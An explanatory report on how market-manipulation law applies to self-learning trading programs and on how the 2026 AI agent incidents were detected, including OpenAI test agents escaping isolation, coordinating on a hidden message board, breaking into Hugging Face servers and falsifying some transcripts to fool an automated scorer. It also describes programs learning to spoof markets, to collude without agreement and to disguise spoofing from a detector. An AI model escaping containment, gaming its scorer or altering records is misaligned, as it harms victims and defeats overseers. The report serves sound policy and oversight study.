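US courts let prosecutors prove intent from circumstances like these because direct evidence of a person's state of mind is rare. But The Hedge Fund Journal doubted that statistics alone would support a criminal conviction. Coscia had argued that his orders were real, that many people traded against them and that everyone cancels orders. At the appeal hearing, Judge Kenneth Ripple pointed to the programmer's testimony about a "decoy" as critical to showing intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017).

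The court distinguished spoofing from lawful cancellation by the trader's intent when placing the order. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explained that an honest trader is willing to trade and cancels only if something happens afterwards, while a spoofer never wants the order filled. This test is hard to apply to a learned strategy. The program may place a large bid and cancel it a second later because each step raised its profits in training, without storing any plan that connects the two.

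| Evidence | Sarao and Coscia | A program that learned to spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a programmer | Sarao's emails and the testimony of Coscia's programmer | A general goal and a list of permitted actions |
| Rules for canceling | Cancel when the price comes close, after some milliseconds or after a partial fill | Perhaps no written rule, only numbers set in training |
| Trading pattern | Almost all large orders canceled | Probably similar |
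| False explanations | Sarao's claim to an exchange that he did everything by hand | None, unless staff noticed the pattern and hid it |

The firm would still have the program's code, the reward it was built to maximize, and any test results. These records could be as damaging as Sarao's emails if the tests showed spoofing and the firm used the program anyway, but they would prove very little about intent if nobody had tested for spoofing.

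### Programs that found manipulation by themselves

Researchers have shown in simulations that a program can learn to manipulate a market without anyone describing manipulation to it. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best candidates, recombines them and changes them at random. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta ran every list in a simulated market with 900 other traders, who responded to the stock's underlying value, its recent trend and chance. The algorithm kept the 400 most profitable of 10,000 lists and replaced many of the others with combinations of those 400. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, which took 15 million market simulations.

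The winning list began with heavy buying, which pushed the price up. Trend-following traders kept the price rising, and the program then sold at the higher prices. Mizuta also ran a backtest, in which a program trades against a fixed series of prices. Because its orders could not move those prices, the program never learned to manipulate them and mostly bought while the stock was cheap.

Mizuta concluded that programs trained only by backtesting are unlikely to learn manipulation. This conclusion is less reassuring for a program that keeps learning after launch, because its live orders move prices, unlike its orders in a backtest. A firm that relied on backtests would also have no warning that the program might learn to manipulate.

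The experiment shows that a search for profit can end in manipulation, but not how often it will. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, and all the lists faced the same traders making the same random choices. The winning list fitted one market history and would be useless in another. Its trades were also real, so it was not spoofing.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested a program that could cancel orders. The program used reinforcement learning, in which it tried actions, received a reward for the results and gradually favored the actions that had earned the highest rewards. The reward was trading profit, less a small cost for each message to the exchange. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders, ten of whom predicted prices from the balance of bids and offers in the order book.

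Byrd first wrote a spoofing program himself and used its orders to train a detector, which gives any sequence of 20 actions a score between 0 and 1. He then used the detector to guide the learning program in two ways. One was to reduce the reward for a profitable trade:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A profit of $1,000 from a sequence that scores 0.9 therefore counts as $100. The other method left the reward unchanged but made the program less likely to choose actions that would raise the score. The last column of the table leaves out the fastest of the ten order-book traders, which Byrd listed separately.

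| Program | Average daily profit | Detector score | Average daily loss of each slower order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rules written by Byrd | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learning, unable to cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Learning, free to place and cancel orders | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Learning, with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Learning, with guided choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

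The unguided program learned to spoof, although the only goal Byrd had given it was to make money. Guidance cut the detector score by at least 90% and profit by about two-thirds. Byrd concluded that the guided programs had learned not to spoof.

His own figures leave some doubt about that. The slower order-book traders still lost about fifty times as much against the guided programs as against the honest rules. The guided programs may have found a legitimate strategy that the simple honest rules missed, or a way of misleading other traders that the detector did not recognize. The score can't show which, because the detector that produced it also guided the programs. Byrd acknowledged that guidance can only prevent behavior the detector recognizes.

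### When spoofing is the best strategy

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a paper from 2023, asked when any successful learning program would spoof. They modeled a market maker whose program considers its own holdings and the imbalance between orders at the best bid and the best offer:

imbalance = (bid volume − offer volume) ÷ (bid volume + offer volume)

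With 300 shares bid and 100 offered, the imbalance is 0.5. A book counts here as buy-heavy when the imbalance is above one-third and sell-heavy when it is below minus one-third. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. A program with shares to sell can therefore attract buyers using orders that are each ordinary on their own, first placing a large bid that makes the book buy-heavy and then offering its shares to the buyers who respond.

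Spoofing is worthwhile for some market makers if offers are more likely to trade than bids when the order book is buy-heavy, and bids are more likely to trade than offers when it is sell-heavy. All six stocks in the test met both conditions. Whether a program spoofs depends on how strongly its owner has set it to avoid large holdings. A program with a strong setting won't spoof, because somebody might fill the large order.

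This result concerns incentives, since Cartea and colleagues did not observe a real program spoofing. Their basic model also assumes that a large order always shifts the balance of the order book. When they relaxed this assumption, the result held for most of the stocks even if the order often failed to shift the balance, but for Cisco and Intel it held only if the order succeeded nearly every time.

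They also found that a program sometimes does better when somebody fills its large bid, because it can quickly resell the shares to the buyers the bid attracted. The bid misleads other traders just as much, but even a person who placed it would not intend to cancel it, so it would fall outside the US definition of spoofing.

### Collusion without an agreement

When Cartea and colleagues put two learning market makers in the same market, the programs learned to take advantage of each other's spoof orders, even though neither could propose this to the other.

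Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found something similar in simulations where reinforcement-learning programs traded on private information about an asset's value. Speculators with such information earn more if they all hold back than if they compete, because heavy trading soon makes the price reflect what they know. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent.

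The programs reached this result in two ways. In some markets they held back until the price suggested that another program had traded aggressively, then did the same, so being the first to trade aggressively cost a program money. In others, the result came from a flaw in how they learned. A program might try aggressive trading, lose money through bad luck and rarely try it again, even though it would have been profitable on average. If every program does this, they all trade cautiously without responding to one another.

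In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected that collusion means a secret agreement and asked how there could be wrongdoing without intent. That is the ordinary meaning of the word, and US antitrust law also generally requires an agreement for price-fixing liability. But other investors lose the same money whether or not the programs agreed. Collusion that comes from the flaw in learning is especially hard for the law to address, because the programs never punish a rival for competing.

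### Trading agents built on language models

The programs in these experiments learned only from profit or a similar score. A language model has also learned from human writing, including much about what traders are forbidden to do, and its developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a simulated market. The models had legitimate tasks, either buying 40 lots cheaply or acting as a market maker. Once a minute during a 12-minute session, each model received the order book and decided what to do. In 1,680 sessions, the surveillance rules for spoofing and layering never raised an alert.

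The only alerts came when a model's new order traded against its own earlier order. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without controls, and in 2 of 30 after a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Trading with oneself deliberately can be wash trading, which fakes market activity, but these trades look careless. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds when asked to design spoofing strategies that would evade surveillance.

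These results are encouraging but narrow. Each session gave a model only about a dozen decisions, and the models did not learn from their profits, whereas Byrd's program trained for ten simulated market days before he measured its results. A language model trained further on trading profits might behave more like Byrd's program, but this experiment did not test that.

Agents can also cause problems together when none of them manipulates the market. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of 15 language models in simulated asset markets, found that profitable agents could increase volatility. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes how one false post could lead many similar agents to trade in the same direction. Their combined orders could match patterns that regulators class as manipulation, even though each agent placed genuine orders. The study did not model the agents' effect on prices, so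 this last point is an argument rather than a finding.

### Who should answer for the program

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argued in 2021 that opaque trading programs could undermine market-abuse laws that depend on intent and causation. Mizuta cited the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's concern that, under US rules, a person who builds a program without meaning to manipulate may not be responsible if the program manipulates the market.

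They could keep the present law and look for intent in the people who use the program. Suppose a firm's compliance staff warn that its program cancels 99 percent of its large orders just after trading on the other side, and the head of trading leaves it running because it makes money. A jury could reasonably infer that he now wants those orders canceled. He could not easily defend himself by claiming that he thought this was allowed. In a later case, the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a trader who said he had not realized that spoofing was wrong, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

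This approach is weak because it favors firms that don't check what their programs are doing. US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors must show that the defendant suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. In a large firm, the developer may know how the program learned, the trader how much it earns, and compliance staff how often it cancels orders, without any of them knowing enough to suspect spoofing.

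A recklessness standard would cover a firm that knew of the risk and ignored it. In guidance that Byrd quoted in 2022, the CFTC wrote that "reckless trading, practices, or conduct" is not spoofing. The statute requires intent to cancel, so Congress would probably have to amend it to cover recklessness. A separate CFTC rule against fraud and manipulation, Rule 180.1, already covers reckless conduct, so the agency may be able to bring some of these cases without new legislation. But a court would need a standard of care to judge whether a firm was reckless. If most firms only backtest their programs, a firm that did the same could argue that it followed normal practice, even though Mizuta's experiment suggests that a backtest can't reveal this kind of manipulation.

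Liability could instead depend on the orders' effect on the market. Article 12(2)(c) of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Regulators can apply it without proving intent, although criminal penalties under a companion directive still require proof of intent. This approach suits learned strategies well, including those in which the program would benefit from having its large order filled.

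However, regulators would then have to prove the effect, and the dispute over Sarao's part in the crash shows that this can be just as difficult. Cartea and colleagues noted that it is unclear how to establish what a market would have looked like without spoofing. Honest orders can also have large effects, as the large fund's hedge probably did on May 6, 2010. If firms risked penalties whenever a large order misled someone, market makers might post fewer bids and offers.

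A duty to supervise avoids much of this difficulty, because a regulator only has to show that a firm failed to test or monitor its program properly. Mizuta wanted the law to make builders prevent manipulation, and Byrd suggested that regulators recommend or require detectors like his. EU rules already require firms to test trading algorithms for unintended behavior, and FINRA requires people who develop them to register as securities traders, as Cartea and colleagues pointed out. The CFTC's abandoned Regulation AT would have required testing for futures too.

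Firms could technically meet such a duty with weak tests. Even a good detector may miss a new strategy, and in one study that *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviewed, a program learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making. Controls also restrict honest trading. In the experiment by Nandi and colleagues, automatic limits stopped Sonnet from trading with itself but reduced its completed market making by about 15 percent, mostly because they restricted the number of prices at which it could quote.

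Supervision still looks like the best basis for ordinary civil cases, with criminal charges reserved for people who knew what their program was doing. Supervision cases would also be faster, because regulators would not have to prove intent, which held up the charges against Sarao. A regulator could ask for a firm's test results as soon as it noticed a suspicious pattern. A fine for poor testing would not deter a firm whose program had earned more than the fine, so the firm should also have to give up the profits, regardless of intent.

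## How quickly the AI agent incidents of 2026 were detected and reconstructed

On the weekend of July 11, 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little or no step-by-step human direction. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running these agents to test how well they could exploit security flaws. It had tried to confine the tests to its own computers and did not intend the attack.

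The table compares the response with the one to the flash crash.

| Step | Hugging Face attack, from July 11, 2026 | Flash crash, from May 6, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone able to act notices the event | 2 days at most | Same day |
| First public account of what happened | 5 days | 12 days |
| Investigators identify who was behind it | 9 days | 5 days for the large fund, years for Sarao |
| Detailed public account | 46 days | 147 days |
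| A public authority brings a case | 128 days | Nearly 5 years |

The 2026 response looks much faster, but investigators had an easier task. They had to explain how one company's agents broke into another company's servers, while the SEC and CFTC staffs in 2010 had to explain why prices fell across whole markets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used an internal software service as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given an impossible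 test task and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI knew that something was wrong before the attack began, although it did not recognize how serious the problem was.

OpenAI listed the early signs in its technical report of August 26. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a security test whose agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

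The agents' heavy use of the software service crashed it on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it, and let the tests resume on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. OpenAI wrote that incident response leaders had not yet been aware of the earlier board or its significance.

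Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. CME had similarly questioned Navinder Sarao about separate incidents without connecting them.

An early alarm could have done more good in this case than in the flash crash. The E-mini's steepest fall took only a few minutes, while the agents were on the internet for three days before they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. The attack itself was also slow by the standards of high-frequency trading. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions from July 11, the busiest day, which works out to about one every eleven seconds.

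OpenAI now uses software to monitor its agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. It claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight, and it had already received alerts in June and July without permanently stopping the tests. It may matter more that OpenAI now tells staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. In 2010, CME's stop logic similarly paused E-mini trading before anyone knew why prices were falling.

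### How the two companies found the source

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers before OpenAI did. Hugging Face explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that its monitoring system uses language models to sort security signals and that a combination of signals revealed the break-in. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13. By then it had also improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

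The company's staff then used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which they said took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own computers.

Within five days, Hugging Face had worked out much of what happened, but not who was responsible. It had reported the incident to law enforcement by July 16, so the authorities also knew about the attack but didn't know its source. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, but Hugging Face suspected that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

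OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. The staff found an outside account where agents had stored files, including Hugging Face passwords and access keys.

OpenAI reported these to Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The software developer Simon Willison called this his favorite detail of the affair in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

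The companies matched their records using details that appeared in both sets, much as FINRA CAT links a broker's records to an exchange's through a shared order number. But no system did this automatically. If OpenAI had not investigated the July 19 alert or had withheld the result, Hugging Face might have needed much longer to identify the source.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 but took longer to stop the models. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. Although OpenAI controlled the computers, it needed ten days from the last alert to find every version.

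### What the outside investigators could see

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27, and the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted from it in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. These logs showed what the agents did to Hugging Face, but OpenAI held most of the records of how they had organized the attack.

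On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood investigate. The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used two main sets of records.

| Record | What it contained | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, which formed over 70,000 messages and files | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
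| Agent transcripts | The actions and chains of thought of about 1,300 agents | Exact times of actions, and some of the activity |

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A selection like this can make agents look more uniformly involved than they were, because it leaves out those that used the message board for other purposes. After the investigators pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, from agents that had used the main message board.

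To test whether this larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13.

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate the missing times, and they checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The consolidated audit trail requires far more precise times. The lack of exact times probably mattered little for an attack that lasted days, but it made it harder to tell which agent had an idea first.

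OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It covered only June 26 to July 13, leaving out the message board's origins in May and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company had responded. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the main model involved.

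OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report and limited it to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

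METR had called for a much broader investigation that would also cover whether particular training had caused the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did in July, but relies on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the tests continue.

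The investigators' 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had reviewed theirs, and they corrected and edited it in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also drew on their work in its own report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore only weak confirmation, especially since both relied on data from OpenAI.

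### Records that agents could alter

Sarao could not change CME's record of the orders he used to mislead other traders, but some of OpenAI's agents changed parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which the recorded action or its result was false. The agents' chains of thought suggest that the deception was aimed at the test's automated scorer, not human investigators.

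The investigators found only small, experimental false entries, which were easy to spot. They saw no sign of larger changes, but a successful attempt to hide evidence might have left none. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by July 19 they had gained enough control over the system behind it to delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, because the agents they studied had tried to delete messages and failed.

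Hugging Face's logs provide a partial check on OpenAI's transcripts, since altering a transcript would not alter the logs. But Hugging Face recovered those logs from a computer that the agents had also controlled. Investigators would be better off with a record that agents can't access.

The amount of text also created uncertainty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would take a person reading 250 words a minute more than thirty working years. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading.

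The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, such as leaving a lot of data out of a chart. Its summaries often repeated an agent's own view of its behavior, and one failed to make clear that an action was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They also wrote that they could not have done the work in the time available without it.

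The records also left the agents' purpose partly uncertain. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many already considered their tasks impossible. METR and Redwood had better evidence, since they could read the agents' messages and chains of thought. In these, agents described the attack as outside their assignment and then joined it.

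A trading program trained only on profit would leave no chain of thought to read. If a person had written the same text, prosecutors could use it much as they used Sarao's emails. But a chain of thought may omit some of what led a model to act, so it is more reliable evidence of what information the model had than of its motive.

### Official inquiries and the California lawsuit

Public authorities first had to ask OpenAI for information. In August, 15 states jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported. California opened a formal investigation the same month and subpoenaed the company, according to The Vanguard USA's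 *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

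The state could sue quickly partly because OpenAI had admitted the agents were its own and had published a detailed account. The state based its case on the company's conduct, so it does not have to prove what any agent intended. This resembles the supervision approach that would suit trading programs that learn to spoof.

The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to investigate a company that holds most of the evidence. California had to ask OpenAI for it, whereas the CFTC could get Sarao's orders from CME without asking him. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that the state accused OpenAI of obstructing its investigations.

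OpenAI told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem found at every major AI laboratory. By mid-November, no court had tested the state's allegations, so the lawsuit had not led to any penalty.

A few days before California sued, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits separately sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. They asked for a halt to further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

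### Incidents that took longer to come out

Other incidents became known more slowly. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google confirmed in September an incident that had occurred in May. An AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on June 18, and the government received a report of it on September 10.

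| Incident | Began | Disclosed or reported | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 16, by Hugging Face | 5 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10, to the government | 84 |
| Anthropic's tests | April | July 30, by Anthropic | 91 to 120 |
| Google | May | September, by Google | 93 to 152 |

The ranges in the last two rows cover every possible date in the months given. All the figures measure the time to public disclosure, which may be much longer than the time to detection. A company could have known about an incident for months before disclosing it, or could have found it later by searching old logs. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, but the dates alone cannot establish that.

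Hugging Face's case probably became public fastest because the victim noticed the attack and published what it knew. A victim that doesn't notice an incident depends on the company that ran the agents to find and report it. The Australian government could have spent 84 days unable to check what the agent had seen, a delay that legal reporting deadlines are meant to shorten.

All of these agents operated in the tests or products of companies whose employees could investigate them and shut them down. None of the incidents involved an AI-run organization, a firm or other body in which AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions. If agents also ran such an organization's monitoring and kept its logs, investigators would have more reason to doubt the records. AI companies already have part of this problem. Johnson reported that METR told Congress that many of them rely mainly on other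 AI systems to monitor models during tests.

The known cases may also give a misleading picture of how quickly incidents are discovered. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cited NBC News. Some of the others may have been minor, but the public cannot judge that or calculate how long OpenAI took to detect them. OpenAI's own count also excludes any incidents it has not noticed.

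## What records and duties are proposed for AI agents, and how far the market lesson carries

The consolidated audit trail gives each account an identifier, records every order, links the records and delivers them to regulators on a fixed schedule. Each rule or proposal for AI agents covers only part of this process. The table describes them as of late 2026.

| Measure | What it records | Who holds the record | When an authority sees it | Status |
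|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | The agent, its deployer and related agents | Deployers and the services an agent uses | On request, perhaps with a warrant | Research proposal |
| EU AI Act, logs | Events while a high-risk system runs | The system's provider and user | On request | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53, incident reports | Date, reasons and a short description | A state office | 15 days after discovery | In force since January 2026 |
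| New York's RAISE Act, incident reports | Critical safety incidents | State regulators | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315, incident reports | Date, reasons and a short description | A state agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits | Whether the developer follows its safety framework | The developer, with redacted copies for the state | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the report, once a year | From January 2028 |
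| White House accord | Whether safety controls work | The company and its outside auditor | No common schedule | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. The ID would contain a unique number and link to information such as the system's documentation, past incidents and any agents it had created. The deployer, the organization that runs the system for users, would send the ID with every request the agent made to an outside service.

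Suppose a man tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates two others to make the calls. The phone company records each calling agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police take an ID to the deployer that ran that agent, and the deployer finds the link to the first agent in its logs. The first agent's deployer can then identify the man's account. FINRA CAT similarly uses shared order numbers to trace a trade back to a customer's account.

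The police could also trace the calls through internet providers, so Chan and colleagues claimed only that IDs might save time. Saving time was a large part of the case for the audit trail too, since the SEC's staff could already request and match records by hand.

A false ID could do more harm than a missing one, because it could lead the police to an innocent person. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent an attacker from forging an ID or altering one on its way to a service. An attacker might also attach someone else's real ID to his own agent. To prevent this, the deployer would have to tie the ID to the particular message the agent sent. Even then, the researchers advised investigators not to rely on IDs alone.

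Users could also avoid the system by running agents on their own computers, or by copying one agent's text into a new session to break the link between the two. Services could slow down or refuse agents without IDs, but they would first have to tell agents apart from people and ordinary software. IDs would probably not have led Hugging Face to OpenAI any sooner in July 2026, because the agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not approved, and OpenAI would have had no reason to attach IDs to traffic it did not know about.

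The ID proposal avoids one of the audit trail's mistakes. The SEC first required the central database to hold customers' names and then spent years removing them. Under the ID proposal, a service might see only a number, while the deployer kept the user's details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggested that a trusted intermediary could hold those details instead and release them when someone had a legal claim. Some privacy risks would remain, because the times and details of an agent's actions could reveal its user's identity, and a government could press deployers for names.

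Shared ownership is a more serious obstacle. An ID is useful only if other companies recognize it, as Chan and colleagues noted, whereas a single company can benefit from software that lets its staff block an agent's actions. The SEC got MIDAS in three years because it could use existing data feeds, but the audit trail needed agreement among rival exchanges and took fourteen. HTTPS, the standard for secure websites, is a more hopeful precedent. It spread without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it. Large services could put similar pressure on deployers, though they would still need a common format.

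### Logs of what agents do

Investigators who have found the right agent still need a log to learn what it did. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or critical infrastructure, to record events automatically. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were postponed in 2026 and will start to apply in December 2027.

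Six months would be far too short for a case like Navinder Sarao's, because the outside analyst may not have reported his spoofing pattern until more than two and a half years after the crash. The Act also leaves the logs with many companies and does not itself set a common format, so investigators could have to match records from different sources, as the SEC's staff did in 2010. An agent that buys supplies or writes software for a company may not count as high-risk.

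When a task passes through several agents, investigators could be unable to follow it from one to the next, even if each company kept a perfect log of its own agent. For example, a person might instruct one agent, which hires a second from another company, which creates a third. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and products for identifying agents, found no technical standard that covered the whole chain. It also found that the EU AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions.

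Storing AI agents' logs may be less of a problem than the audit trail's budget suggests. The outside investigators of the July attack had about 1,300 transcripts. At a million tokens each and roughly four characters per token, they would take up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. But that was one incident at one company. The audit trail's planners underestimated its volume tenfold, even though they could already measure the market. Nobody has a comparable starting figure for AI agents across the economy, so any forecast of what it would cost to collect all their logs centrally would be even less reliable.

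### Incident reports and their deadlines

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois adopted the 24-hour rule but shortened the 15-day deadline to 72 hours, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

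The EU AI Act also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems will generally have 15 days, or ten if someone has died and two for the most serious disruptions. Since August 2025, companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

None of the three state reporting deadlines would have changed much in July 2026. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and told the public on July 21. If all three laws had been in force and had required it to report the attack, it would have had until July 23 in New York and Illinois and until August 4 in California. The deadlines could matter more for a company that wanted to keep an incident quiet, but they do not help with an incident the developer has not noticed.

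The attack might not have been reportable anyway. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text of SB 315, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage;
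- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The July attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the clause on deception seems relevant. Some agents falsified their transcripts, but apparently to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that increased the risk of a catastrophe. California's definition is similar. OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

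A threshold this high excludes many early warnings. An equivalent rule for markets would have required a report on the crash of May 6, 2010, which everyone had seen, but not on the burst of rejection messages that Sarao had caused six weeks earlier. A lower threshold would bring in more warnings, but also many trivial reports that officials would have to sort through.

The reports contain little. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it, according to the text of the law on the legal research site CounselStack. Officials would learn that something had happened and which company to question, but they would still need the logs to reconstruct it. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote that California would need to ensure that enough information about serious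 incidents reached the government. They also treated how to sort the reports as a choice the state still had to make.

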